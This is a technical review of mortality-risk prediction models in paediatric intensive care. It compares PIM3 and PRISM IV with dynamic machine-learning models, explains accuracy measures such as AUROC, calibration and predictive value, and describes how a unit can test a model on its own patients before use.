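# Using mortality-risk prediction models in paediatric intensive care: trust, verification and decision support

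## Mortality-risk scores in children's intensive care

A mortality-risk score is a computed probability that a patient will die within a stated period or before leaving hospital. Paediatric intensive care units (PICUs) have used such scores since the 1980s, mainly to judge whether more children die in a unit than expected, given how sick they were on arrival. More recently, researchers have built machine-learning models that recompute the risk as new data arrive during the stay, hoping that clinicians will use the result to treat individual children rather than to assess units. Few models have been used this way in a working hospital.

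### The unit and its patients

Children come to a PICU because an organ is failing or may soon fail. Machines and drugs then do part of that organ's work. For example, a ventilator breathes for the child, or an infusion maintains blood pressure. PICANet (2026), the audit network for the United Kingdom and Ireland, counted 18,021 admissions in 2024, about 50 a day across 31 units. Roughly 41% were under one year old, 28.5% had respiratory illness and 27.4% had heart conditions. Many stays are short and go as expected. *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden* (Engerström, Daham and colleagues, 2026) reports a median stay of 31 hours in Sweden's four PICUs, where nearly half the admissions followed an operation or heart procedure.

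A senior intensive care doctor usually leads the team and is responsible for the treatment plan. Nurses watch the child continuously and adjust treatment within agreed limits. Surgeons, cardiologists and other specialists advise. Parents take part in the most important decisions, especially whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, such as mechanical ventilation, without which the child would be expected to die.

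The time available varies widely. When a child in another hospital needs urgent transfer, British and Irish transport teams set off within 30 minutes of the clinical decision in 69% of cases. *Death by neurologic criteria and organ donation in German pediatric intensive care* (Mand, Donath and colleagues, 2026) reports that children who died after failed resuscitation had spent a median of one day in the unit, compared with five days for children who died after doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment.

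Most children admitted to intensive care survive. PICANet recorded 689 deaths in 2024, or 3.8% of admissions, a share that has barely changed since 2022. Mand and colleagues counted 219 deaths among 11,095 admissions to 33 German units between May 2023 and July 2025, or 2.0%. Mortality in the Swedish PICUs was 2.5% between 2016 and 2022. These rates are not directly comparable because the German network excludes newborns up to 27 days old and the Swedish analysis excludes children who were transferred to another intensive care unit.

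The risk can be far higher elsewhere. *Internal validation and evaluation of the predictive performance of models*, a study of two hospitals in Mashhad, Iran, reported PICU mortality of 12.4% in 2017–18. *A Retrospective Epidemiological Study of Mortality in a Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* cites earlier work that found rates of 8.9% in China and 25% in Mozambique. A single child's score means little without the unit's baseline risk, which is the average risk for its patients. For example, a predicted risk of 5% is more than double the German average but less than half the average in Mashhad.

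About half of the German deaths followed a decision to withdraw or limit life-sustaining treatment. Mortality scores therefore predict an outcome that depends partly on what doctors and parents decide.

### PIM3 and PRISM IV

The two most widely used scores are static, meaning that staff compute them once, from data gathered around admission. PIM3, the third Paediatric Index of Mortality, estimates the probability of death in the unit. Straney, Clements and colleagues (2013), in *Paediatric index of mortality 3*, fitted it to 53,112 admissions at 60 intensive care units in Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Units in Australia and New Zealand fill in the ANZPIC Registry's *ANZPICR Data Collection Form* (2026) with the observations at a doctor's first face-to-face contact with the child, taken no later than an hour after admission. Some readings can therefore predate the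 child's arrival.

PIM3 is a logistic regression. Each input carries a weight, and the weighted inputs add up to a number L, the logarithm of the odds of death. A fixed formula then turns L into a probability:

$$P = \frac{e^{L}}{1 + e^{L}}$$

When L is 0 the probability is 50%; at −3 it is about 5%, and at −5 it is under 1%. Arias López, Prata-Barbosa and Lima-Setta (2024), in *Severity of illness scores in the pediatric intensive care unit*, give these terms for the sum:

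| Input | Contribution to L |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.7928 |
| Pupils do not react to light | +3.8233 |
| Planned admission | −0.5378 |
| Mechanical ventilation in the first hour | +0.9763 |
| Base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), ignoring its sign | +0.0671 per unit |
| Systolic blood pressure (SBP), in mmHg | −0.0431 × SBP + 0.1716 × SBP²/1,000 |
| Fraction of oxygen breathed (FiO₂) over oxygen pressure in arterial blood (PaO₂) | +0.4214 × 100 × FiO₂/PaO₂ |
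| Recovery from heart surgery with a bypass machine | −1.2246 |
| Recovery from a heart procedure without bypass | −0.8762 |
| Recovery from other surgery | −1.5164 |
| Very-high-risk diagnosis, such as liver failure or cardiac arrest before admission | +1.6225 |
| High-risk diagnosis, such as inflammation of the heart muscle | +1.0725 |
| Low-risk diagnosis, such as asthma or bronchiolitis | −2.1766 |

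An invented case shows how the weights affect the predicted risk. An eighteen-month-old arrives as an emergency and goes straight onto a ventilator. The pupils react, systolic pressure is 80 mmHg, base excess is −4, and the child is breathing 40% oxygen with an arterial oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg. If the diagnosis is bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, L is −4.86 and the risk is 0.8%. The same readings give a risk of 6.4% with pneumonia, which is on none of the three diagnosis lists, and 26% with leukaemia after the first course of chemotherapy. The choice between bronchiolitis and pneumonia, which can be hard to tell apart at the bedside in the first hour, therefore changes the predicted risk eightfold.

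If the child with pneumonia also had unreactive pupils, the predicted risk of death would rise from 6.4% to 76%. In the Swedish registry, 112 of the 163 children whose pupils did not react to light died, which supports giving this sign so much weight.

PRISM IV, the current Pediatric Risk of Mortality score, comes from the United States and uses more laboratory data. Pollack, Holubkov and colleagues, in *The Pediatric Risk of Mortality Score* (2016), built it on 10,078 admissions, of which 2.7% ended in death (1.3% to 5.0% across sites). It has the same logistic form. Its inputs include the child's age, where the child was admitted from, cardiac arrest in the previous 24 hours, cancer, and whether the main problem lies in a low-risk organ system such as the kidneys or the blood. It also uses two point scores, a neurologic score covering pupils and level of consciousness, and a second score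 covering heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood gases, glucose, potassium, kidney function, blood counts and clotting. With the weights that Arias López and colleagues print, each neurologic point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.22, and each point on the second score multiplies them by about 1.18.

PRISM IV uses vital signs from the first four hours of PICU care and laboratory results from as early as two hours before admission. It predicts death before leaving hospital, whereas PIM3 predicts death before leaving the PICU. These two mortality rates can differ widely. In Mashhad, hospital mortality was 16.1%, nearly four percentage points higher than PICU mortality.

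Both scores are meant to make units comparable. The predicted probabilities of death for all a unit's patients add up to the number of deaths expected from that mix of children. The standardised mortality ratio is the number of observed deaths divided by this expected number. If the probabilities for 500 children sum to 20 and 16 children die, the ratio is 0.8. PICANet calculates the ratio for every unit it audits and found no statistical outliers for 2022–2024. The short window for taking readings matters because later readings partly reflect the treatment. If later readings were used, a unit that let its patients deteriorate would seem to have admitted sicker children, and its ratio would improve. Pollack and colleagues shortened PRISM's window as part of an effort to reduce bias.

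Arias López and colleagues write that the probability from either score cannot be interpreted for a single patient and should not guide decisions to limit life support. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society puts a similar warning on its *Severity Score and Risk of Death Calculators*, which it recommends to clinicians and researchers but not for managing individual patients.

One reason is that the score does not change after admission, however the child responds to treatment. Another is that both scores treat a missing measurement as normal, on the assumption that staff would have ordered the test if they had been worried. Only 47% of the Swedish admissions had complete PIM3 data. In a large North American registry, the standard score for consciousness, which PRISM uses and PIM does not, was missing for 60% of the children, and the PRISM formula counted those children as fully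 alert. An average over thousands of admissions can still be useful despite many such gaps, but a doctor looking at one child cannot tell from the percentage alone whether a value counted as normal was actually measured.

### Measures of accuracy

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. With an AUROC of 0.90, the child who died has the higher score in 90 of 100 such pairs; at 0.50, the ranking is no better than chance. Arias López and colleagues call values from 0.80 to 0.89 good and values above 0.90 excellent.

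Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a score assigns a 20% risk of death to each of 50 children, about 10 of them should die. A score can rank children well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every prediction, for example, would leave the AUROC unchanged because the children would stay in the same order, but the score would then predict half as many deaths. Engerström and colleagues found a similar problem in Sweden. Across all the units in their study, PIM3 had an AUROC of 0.93, but only 69 deaths occurred for every 100 it predicted. Among children in the lower half of predicted risk, the figure was 27. In Mashhad, by contrast, 137 deaths occurred for every 100 predicted.

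Such a ratio may mean that Swedish care is better than the care given to the patients in the original data, or that the formula fits Swedish patients poorly. The ratio alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The remaining measures apply once somebody sets a threshold and the score flags every child above it. Suppose a unit admits 1,000 children, 30 of whom die, and the score flags 90:

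| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 904 | 910 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the score flagged, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of survivors that it did not flag, here 904 of 970, or 93%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who died. In this unit it is 24 of 90, or about 27%, so most flagged children survive, even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high. Positive predictive value is the most relevant of the three measures for a clinician whose patient has just been flagged.

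### What machine learning adds, and how little of it reaches care

Machine learning here means fitting a model to past patients with recorded outcomes so that it can estimate the outcomes of new ones. By that definition PIM3, which uses logistic regression, is machine learning too. *Use of Supervised Machine Learning Applications in Pediatric Critical Care Medicine Research*, a 2024 review by Heneghan, Walker and colleagues, covered 141 studies, in which logistic regression was the most common method. Newer models with access to the electronic record can use far more inputs than staff could enter by hand, including monitor signals and free text. They can also recalculate the risk throughout the stay, which makes them dynamic models.

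Much of the published work had not taken advantage of this. The final models in the review used a median of 11 inputs, about as many as PIM3. One study in five used continuous signals and one in seven used text. Only 43 articles described models meant to predict repeatedly, compared with 84 whose models were meant to predict at a single moment.

One comparison, now dated, suggests that a new algorithm improves prediction little when the inputs stay the same. In *An Artificial Neural Network–Based Pediatric Mortality Risk Score* (2021), Ghanad Poor, West and colleagues trained a neural network on the inputs of PRISM III and PIM2, the predecessors of today's scores, using the records of 102,945 children with infections. The network reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.844 for PRISM III. An ordinary logistic regression fitted to the same records reached 0.862, so two-thirds of the improvement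 came from refitting and only a third from the network. The study used only early admission data and did not test what repeated updating might add.

Only 20 of the 141 studies (14%) that Heneghan and colleagues reviewed reported external validation, that is, a test on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Four in five studies reported an AUROC, while two in five reported a positive predictive value. The reviewers reasonably object to this reliance on AUROC, but they wrongly claim that a model which always predicted survival would do well by AUROC when deaths are rare. Such a model would have high accuracy, since it would be right for 970 of the 1,000 children above, but its AUROC would be 0.50 because it would give every child the same risk.

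At publication, one of the 141 models was in clinical use. The reviewers then wrote to the authors and learned what had happened to 64 of the models. Hospitals were actively using 17 and had never put 34 into operation. The other 13 were either running silently, with their output hidden from clinicians, or no longer running.

*From bytes to bedside* (Schouten and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 262 studies of AI in newborn and paediatric intensive care, two-thirds of them from newborn units, and found no model in routine practice. It rated 77% of the studies at high risk of bias, mostly because the samples were too small.

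The two counts conflict less than they seem to. Schouten and colleagues judged models by what the published studies reported. The figure of 17 comes from authors who later described their own projects, and those with a working model may have been more likely to reply. Heneghan and colleagues also included models for emergency departments and general wards, and fewer than a third of their studies were about predicting death. Many of the 17 models in use therefore probably do not predict death.

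Both reviews predate 2025, and the earlier of their searches ended in July 2022, so neither shows what hospitals use today. Static scores do remain in use. In May 2026, Engerström and colleagues still described PIM3 as the most widely used scoring tool in Scandinavian units that treat critically ill children.

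## Deciding what the score is for and choosing a model

Before a unit chooses a model, it has to decide what someone will do differently when the score is high. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting pediatric mortality* lists making treatment decisions, allocating resources, comparing units and counselling families as reasons to predict death in intensive care. These purposes need different predictions, and a wrong prediction does far more harm in some than in others.

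### Six uses, from the least to the most costly error

| Use | What to predict | How far ahead | How often to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing units | Death before leaving the unit or hospital | The whole stay | Once, from readings around admission |
| Ordering the ward round | Deterioration that needs a senior decision | The coming shift, about 12 hours | Before each round |
| Prompting a review | Deterioration that staff can still prevent or treat | 1 to 12 hours | At least hourly |
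| Planning transfer or discharge | Need for intensive care | 6 to 72 hours | Every 6 to 12 hours while a move is likely |
| Informing a prognosis | Survival and later disability | To discharge and for months afterwards | Before each family meeting and after any large change |
| Limiting treatment | Outcome if full treatment continues | Months to years | No fixed interval; after the child has had time to respond to treatment |

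The times in the table are working judgements rather than tested standards.

Comparing units is the safest use of a mortality-risk score because no child's treatment depends on a single score. A unit wrongly marked as an outlier can review its case notes. PIM3 and PRISM IV are already used for this purpose. A model that keeps updating would be less suitable, because measurements taken later in a child's stay partly reflect the unit's own treatment.

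If the score puts children in the wrong order for the ward round, one of them waits perhaps an hour longer for the senior doctor, with a nurse watching throughout. Errors are more serious when the score is used to prompt reviews. Each false alarm takes a doctor away from other patients, and after enough of them staff stop responding. If the score misses a deterioration, the child still has the unit's ordinary monitoring, but this is tolerable only if nobody has become less watchful because the score was low.

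A model can update often and still predict over a long period. For example, it may recalculate every three hours the probability that a child will die at any time before going home. A child with relapsed leukaemia could have a predicted risk of 40% for three weeks without needing an extra visit on any particular night. An alarm needs a model that predicts what will happen in the next few hours, however often the software runs.

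A child who leaves intensive care too early can deteriorate on a ward where each nurse has several patients. Predicting death is the wrong basis for deciding when a child can leave, since a child may be very unlikely to die and still need a ventilator tomorrow. Laksana, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Extraneous Variables*, trained the same type of network on one Los Angeles unit's records to predict death and readmission. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 for death in the unit with 24 hours of data, but only 0.64 for readmission within 72 hours of leaving. Developers have since built models that predict the need for care itself. *Clinical assessment of the criticality index* describes one, the Criticality Index-Dynamic, which predicts whether a child will be in intensive care at four intervals between 6 and 30 hours ahead. A unit that wants help with bed planning should start with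 a model of that kind rather than a mortality score.

Parents may make decisions based on a prognosis, and a doctor who has given one cannot easily take it back. Parents also want to know what their child's life will be like, which is harder to predict. *Supervised Machine Learning for PICU Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for death but 0.74 for new disability, defined as a rise of at least three points on a scale of daily functioning. Of the children the model flagged for new disability, 30% developed it.

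A mistaken decision to limit treatment can end the life of a child who would have recovered, and nothing that happens afterwards will reveal the mistake. A model used for this decision should predict the outcome if treatment continued, but none of the models below does. Hospital records do not contain that outcome for children whose treatment was stopped.

### Three models that update during the stay

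Three groups published dynamic models for predicting death in the PICU between 2017 and 2022. The newer PICU models described below predict only once, from early data, so they do not replace these older models. All the results come from stored records, and no clinician in these studies saw the score while treating a child.

The Los Angeles model is a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in time order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. In *Continuous Prediction of Mortality in the PICU*, Aczon, Ledbetter and colleagues (2021) developed it on 12,516 stays by 9,070 children at one hospital between January 2010 and February 2019. They used half the data for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. The network has 430 inputs from the electronic record, including vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and breathing support, but not diagnoses. Recording bronchiolitis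 rather than pneumonia, which changes a PIM3 risk eightfold, therefore does not directly affect its output. Each time staff chart something new, the network combines the latest known values with its memory and updates the child's probability of dying in the unit.

Trujillo Rivera, Chamberlain and colleagues, a group in Washington, DC, built the Criticality Index-Mortality on 27,354 admissions between 2009 and 2018 from a national database of electronic records (*Dynamic Mortality Risk Predictions for Children in ICUs*, 2022). Every six hours, up to hour 180, it estimates a child's risk of dying before leaving hospital. *The criticality Index-mortality* (2022) describes a version rebuilt for one hospital, Children's National, on 8,399 admissions, 312 of which ended in death.

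The rebuilt version works in three-hour periods. For each of 30 laboratory tests and six vital signs, the software computes the number of measurements in the period and their average, spread, maximum and minimum. If staff did not measure one of these, the software carries its last value forward and sets the count to zero. It adds age, sex, the drugs given in each of 143 classes, and the hours the child has spent on and off breathing support. A neural network with three layers of 32 units takes the current period's data and the change since the previous period. A logistic regression then converts the network's output into a probability of death.

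PROMPT, the Pediatric Risk of Mortality Prediction Tool, needs far less data. *A deep learning model for real-time mortality prediction in critically ill children* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool, which uses only age, weight and seven vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and three measures of blood pressure). Its convolutional neural network slides small filters along 24 hours of readings to pick out patterns such as falling blood pressure. For each child who died, Kim and colleagues took a 24-hour window ending 6, 12, 24, 48 or 60 hours before death, and for each survivor they took one window at random. They developed the model on 1,977 admissions to Severance Hospital in Seoul, where 15.3% of patients died, and validated it externally on 364 admissions to Samsung Medical Center, where 9.6% died.

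| Model and test patients | Outcome | Time of prediction | Model's AUROC | Static score's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles network, 2,475 stays of at least a day | Death in the unit | Hour 12 | 0.94 | PRISM III 0.89; PIM 2 0.88 |
| Criticality Index-Mortality, national, 3,453 admissions | Death in hospital | Every 6 hours | 0.85 overall | – |
| Criticality Index-Mortality, Children's National, about 1,000 admissions | Death in hospital | Every 3 hours | 0.85 overall | – |
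| PROMPT, Severance | Death in the unit | 24 hours before death | 0.93 | PIM3 0.77 |
| PROMPT, Severance | Death in the unit | 60 hours before death | 0.89 | PIM3 0.79 |
| PROMPT, Samsung | Death in the unit | 24 hours before death | 0.95 | PIM3 0.88 |
| PROMPT, Samsung | Death in the unit | 48 hours before death | 0.85 | PIM3 0.88 |
| PROMPT, Samsung | Death in the unit | 60 hours before death | 0.88 | PIM3 0.88 |

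The Los Angeles comparison is the fairest of these, because the network and PRISM III both used twelve hours of intensive care data to predict mortality in the same children. However, the network was compared only with the previous generation of scores, and all the test patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data. Aczon and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.99 for predictions made 24 hours before the end of the stay. This has little practical meaning, because clinicians don't know in advance when a stay will end, and by then many survivors are nearly ready to leave.

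Aczon, Ledbetter and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Mortality Risk Predictions in Pediatric Critical Care Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared a forerunner of the network with two other algorithms, giving all three the same 300 or so variables and testing them at hour 12 on 2,849 stays. Logistic regression reached 0.861, about the same as PIM 2 at 0.863. An ordinary neural network without memory reached 0.888, and the recurrent network reached 0.934. Hundreds of extra inputs and local training therefore did not improve on PIM 2 by themselves, and most of the improvement appeared only when the algorithm could follow the course of the stay. The regression may have been a weak comparison, though, because the training set had only about 600 deaths from which to fit 300 weights. Ghanad Poor and colleagues, whose network used only admission data, doubted that their own small gain mattered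 clinically.

There is no comparable evidence for the Criticality Index-Mortality. *The criticality Index-mortality* did not test the model against PIM or PRISM on the same children, and the main results of Trujillo Rivera and colleagues include no such comparison. The Children's National version had an AUROC of only 0.78 at hour 3, when its task is most like that of a static score. This is within the range of 0.75 to 0.83 that *Development of a machine learning model for predicting pediatric mortality* gives for PIM3 at different centres. The model's AUROC rose to a maximum of 0.89 at hour 81.

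The pooled figures also obscure how few children they are based on. The Children's National test set contained 12% of the admissions, with roughly 37 deaths, but each child appears in it once for every three hours of stay. The confidence interval for the pooled AUROC is 0.84 to 0.86, while the interval for hour 3 alone is 0.69 to 0.87. When the predicted risk was 50% or more, 59% of the predictions were for a child who died, a high positive predictive value for this field. Together with the reported accuracy and negative predictive value, this implies a sensitivity of about 30%, so at that threshold the model would have missed most of the time periods belonging to children who died.

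Both versions were well calibrated on average, but in the national data the slope of the calibration line ranged from 0.87 to 1.42 between time periods. A slope of 1.42 means that observed mortality rose by 1.42 percentage points for each percentage point of predicted risk. A unit that reads the output as a literal percentage would be wrong by different amounts on different days of the stay.

Kim and colleagues conclude that PROMPT outperformed PIM3 and did equally well in both hospitals, but their figures support this only for predictions made within a day of death. At Samsung, PIM3 did better than PROMPT 48 hours before death and about equally well at 60 hours, although PIM3 used no data recorded after the first hour of the stay.

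Counting back from a known death also makes prediction easier than it would be in live use. At the bedside, PROMPT would score every child every hour, so a survivor who stayed five days would have about 120 chances to set off a false alarm, whereas Kim and colleagues gave each survivor only one chance. In their Samsung test, at 24 hours before death, the model flagged 85% of the children who died and 11% of survivors, and a third of the flagged children died. With the same two rates in a unit where 3.8% of children die, as in the United Kingdom and Ireland, 23% of flagged children would die. The displayed score also has no clear horizon, because it averages five models trained for five different lead times.

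The three models can't be ranked by AUROC from these results. PIM3 is a fixed formula, but its AUROC was 0.77 at Severance, 0.88 at Samsung and 0.93 in the Swedish registry. Differences in patient mix changed its AUROC by more than replacing PIM3 with any of these algorithms improved AUROC at Samsung. To find out whether the Los Angeles network is better than the Criticality Index-Mortality, a unit would have to run both on the same children.

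### Treatments as inputs

A doctor who starts an adrenaline infusion has already judged that the child is in danger. If the model takes the infusion as an input, the score rises a moment later. The higher score will often be correct, but the doctor learns nothing from it. A model with treatments among its inputs partly measures the staff's concern, and its AUROC does not measure how much of its performance comes from that concern.

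The Criticality Index-Mortality includes this information by design. Its developers describe it as a combination of physiology, therapy and intensity of care. In their analysis at Children's National, the ten inputs that mattered most often included time already spent in the unit, hours on a ventilator and hours since ventilation ended.

Removing the drugs and ventilator settings would not resolve the concern, because staff measure more often when they are worried. Laksana and colleagues predicted death using only the number of entries in the chart, with an AUROC of 0.66 after three hours and 0.81 after 24. They also trained a network on random numbers that had the same timing as real measurements, and its best AUROC was 0.66. The Criticality Index-Mortality uses the count of measurements in each period as an input.

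Treatments added very little accuracy in Los Angeles. Laksana and colleagues cite their group's earlier finding that leaving out all treatments reduced the AUROC by less than 1%, while using treatments without physiology gave much worse predictions. The vital signs and laboratory results already contained most of the predictive information in the treatments. A unit there could have used a model without treatments and lost almost no accuracy. The same test is worth requesting from any developer.

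PROMPT goes furthest in this direction. Monitors record its seven vital signs automatically at least once an hour, so how often they are measured carries little information about how worried the staff are. But vital signs alone can mislead. A blood pressure of 90 has a different meaning in a child on three infusions than in a child on no drugs, and PROMPT has no input that distinguishes the two.

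Whether the model should include treatments depends on what it is used for. A senior doctor planning a round for twenty children may welcome a number that combines physiology with the overnight team's decisions, because it saves reading every chart. An alarm meant to prompt a review is no use to the bedside team if it goes off only after they have acted. In a comparison of units, including treatments makes the units that treat most look better, because every child put on a ventilator adds to the unit's expected deaths. PIM3 already has this problem to a small degree, since its formula multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7 if a child is ventilated in the first hour.

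### Why a recurrent network can react late

Memory improved the Los Angeles network, but it also makes the network's predictions slower to respond to sudden changes. The network computes each prediction from a store of numbers that summarises the stay so far, and each new set of readings changes that store only a little. If a child has been stable for three weeks and then suddenly deteriorates, the prediction may take several updates to fully reflect the deterioration.

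*Improving Recurrent Neural Network Responsiveness to Acute Clinical Events* (Ledbetter, Laksana and colleagues, 2020) measured the delay on records from the same unit. In one child who later died, the score for level of consciousness fell from 7 to 4 between two readings, and the standard network lowered its estimate of the probability of survival from 0.76 to 0.70. In another child, a sharp rise in creatinine, which is a sign of kidney failure, moved the estimate from 0.89 to 0.88. The same weakness affected the start of a stay, when the network's first predictions were nearly identical for all children.

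Their remedy was to enter each new set of readings several times in a row, both in training and in use, and to display only the last prediction. This gives the network's memory more steps to adjust to the new readings. With five repetitions, the predicted probability of survival dropped from 0.69 to 0.50 with the fall in consciousness and from 0.75 to 0.71 with the rise in creatinine. The standard network lagged by one to two hours after either event. Adding an attention layer, which lets a network look back directly at earlier inputs, did not make it more responsive.

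Over the whole test group, repetition raised the AUROC one hour after admission from 0.77 to 0.83. At 12 hours the two versions were almost equal, at 0.914 and 0.919. So a developer could report a respectable AUROC at 12 hours without anyone noticing that the model reacts an hour or two late. That delay could take up most of the useful warning time for a review alarm, but it hardly matters for a daily ward round.

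The remedy also calls for caution, because Ledbetter and colleagues defined responsiveness as the average size of the change in prediction after an acute event, in either direction. A model whose predictions change more therefore scores better, whether or not the changes are correct. A probe that slips off a finger can look like a sudden fall in oxygen, and a network that reacts strongly to real falls will probably react strongly to false ones. A unit considering this method should therefore also count the alarms it raises in children who were well.

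The other two models also have delays. The Criticality Index-Mortality at Children's National is not recurrent, but a change early in a three-hour period may not affect the score until the period ends. PROMPT updates hourly using a 24-hour window, so deterioration in the last hour is a small part of the input.

### Newer models

*Supervised Machine Learning for PICU Outcome Prediction* offers the most direct comparison between a recent algorithm and an established score. It used the 10,078 admissions on which Pollack and colleagues had built PRISM IV, but replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model used only the physiological readings, without the diagnoses and admission details that PRISM IV adds. Its AUROC of 0.89 was comparable to that of the original regression, so it did not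 predict better, but needing fewer inputs could save work. The model had a positive predictive value of 92% but a sensitivity of 26%. In a test set of about 1,500 children, this corresponds to about 12 flagged children, 11 of whom died, and about 30 deaths among children who were not flagged.

*Data subdivision approach enhances machine learning-based mortality prediction in pediatric ICU patients* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes models based on age, sex and 20 first-day blood measurements in 8,629 children at one hospital in Zhejiang, China. A stacked model, which combines the predictions of several algorithms, reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression on the same inputs. This is a larger gain over regression than most studies of first-day data have found. At the chosen threshold, the stacked model identified 71% of the children who died, and 24% of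 the children it flagged died. Chen and colleagues tested it only on other children from the same hospital, and they had excluded 1,699 patients with more than half their data missing. A unit using the model would still need a prediction for such children, or a rule for what to do without one.

The same study's positive predictive values can mislead anyone using them to choose a model. Some of its alternative models have values of about 46%, nearly twice that of the stacked model, even though they wrongly flag more survivors. This is possible only if deaths were much more common in their test data. Combined with the models' sensitivity and specificity, these values imply a death rate of about 23%, which is what the hospital's records would show if four in five survivors were removed. In the real population, where 5.5% died, the best of these values would fall to around 15%.

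Nutman and colleagues developed a simpler model, PRIME (the Pediatric Risk of Mortality Evaluation), using data from the first 24 hours in the unit. It is a ridge logistic regression, which limits the size of the weights so that no single input dominates by chance. On held-out patients from a single-centre set of 15,241 admissions, it had an AUROC of 0.93 and significantly outperformed an electronic version of a general severity score. It has not yet been tested on patients from other hospitals. Its developers intend it for risk adjustment between units, but the length of the 24-hour window is a drawback for that purpose.

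These three models have not been shown to improve on the Los Angeles network. PRIME has nearly as high an AUROC, but it was tested on different children and used twice as many hours of data. None of the three models updates its prediction during the stay, so they are alternatives to PIM3 and PRISM IV more than to the dynamic models.

There is even less evidence for using language models for this purpose. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) used MIMIC-IV, a database of adult patients. *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units* (2025) compared large language models with smaller ones at predicting shock, a failure of blood supply to the organs. Results in adults do not easily apply to children, because a heart rate of 140 is alarming in an adult but normal in a newborn. A vendor who proposes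 a language model for a PICU should show its results in critically ill children, alongside those of PIM3 and a simple regression on the same records.

### Grounds for rejecting a model

A unit can rule out many candidates from the published paper, before it spends anything on testing. Any one of these is enough:

- The model predicts a different outcome from the one the decision depends on, such as death when the question is whether a child can manage on the ward.
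- Its horizon is longer than the time in which staff could act, however often it recomputes.
- For comparing units, it uses treatments or readings from well after admission.
- For review alarms, its developers tested it only on windows chosen by counting back from death, and never hour by hour through whole stays.
- For review alarms, its score rises only after staff have already stepped up treatment or monitoring.
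- At the unit's own baseline risk, a threshold that catches an acceptable share of deaths would flag more children than staff could review.
- It does no better than PIM3, PRISM IV or a simple regression on the same children at the same hour.
- For limiting treatment, it learned from recorded deaths without separating those that followed a decision to stop life support.

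## Testing the score on the unit's own patients before anyone sees it

A model that looks sound in its published paper may still fail on the unit's own patients. The unit can check this in four steps. First, it runs the model on stored records, as if the software had been in use at the time. Second, it recalibrates the output to local mortality. Third, it tests the recalibrated model in subgroups of children. Finally, it runs a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but the staff treating them cannot see the output.

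The cheap steps come first. A replay needs only an analyst and an extract of the records, and a poor result can end the project before anyone pays for a live data feed. Recalibration comes before the subgroup tests because a model that predicts too many deaths overall will do so in nearly every subgroup, which makes real differences between groups hard to see.

### How accuracy changes at a new hospital

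Models usually lose some accuracy at a new hospital, but the size of the loss is hard to predict. The preprint *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies that predicted acute deterioration in adult intensive care. Only 39 included an external validation, among them 14 of the 214 that predicted death. AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital (95% interval 0.017 to 0.064). It fell by more than 0.05 in 39% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9%, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.14. Models that predicted death did no better or worse than the rest.

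When AUROC rises at a new hospital, Rockenschaub and colleagues take it as a sign that the two hospitals' patients differ too much for the two figures to be compared, so a rise isn't evidence that the model works well. They also suspect that their average understates the drop, since researchers who plan an external test may build more robust models. A model can fail even when its AUROC falls only slightly. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, AUROC dropped only mildly at an unseen hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings the models did worse there than making no predictions at all.

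That search ended in April 2022 and covered adults, but a newer test on children supports the same conclusion. In *Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Events Among Hospitalized Children*, Strutz, Liang and colleagues (2025) used data from 135,621 admissions to three American hospitals. They trained several models at two hospitals to predict a critical event within 12 hours, meaning invasive ventilation, a drug to support the circulation, or death. They then tested the models on later patients at those hospitals and on patients at the third.

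| Tool | AUROC, later patients at the training hospitals | AUROC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Recurrent network | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| pCART, the group's earlier model for wards | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Bedside PEWS, a points score (vital signs only) | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The bottom row is the most useful for interpreting the others. Bedside PEWS is a fixed score, so its rise of 0.03 suggests that children at the new hospital were easier to rank. The boosted trees should have gained from that too, but they lost 0.03, a drop of about 0.06 relative to the fixed score. Their lead over plain regression shrank from 0.06 to 0.02.

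A unit can use the same method by running PIM3 alongside the new model in its replay. If both do worse than published, the local patients are probably harder to rank. If only the new model does worse, the problem is probably in the model or in the data it receives.

We can learn little from these figures about predicting death in particular. Of the 2,543 children at the new hospital who had a critical event, 77% were ventilated and 41 died. The study covered emergency departments and wards as well as intensive care.

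### Replaying the model on stored records

For a replay, the analyst picks recent admissions that were not used to build the model and fixes the scoring times in advance, say every three hours from admission. Each time, the software scores every child then in the unit, using only what was in the record at that moment.

Time stamps complicate this test. A blood sample has a collection time and a later time when the result reached the record. If the replay uses the collection time, the model gets a potassium value before any doctor could have read it. Diagnosis codes can be a bigger problem, because hospitals often assign them after the child has gone home.

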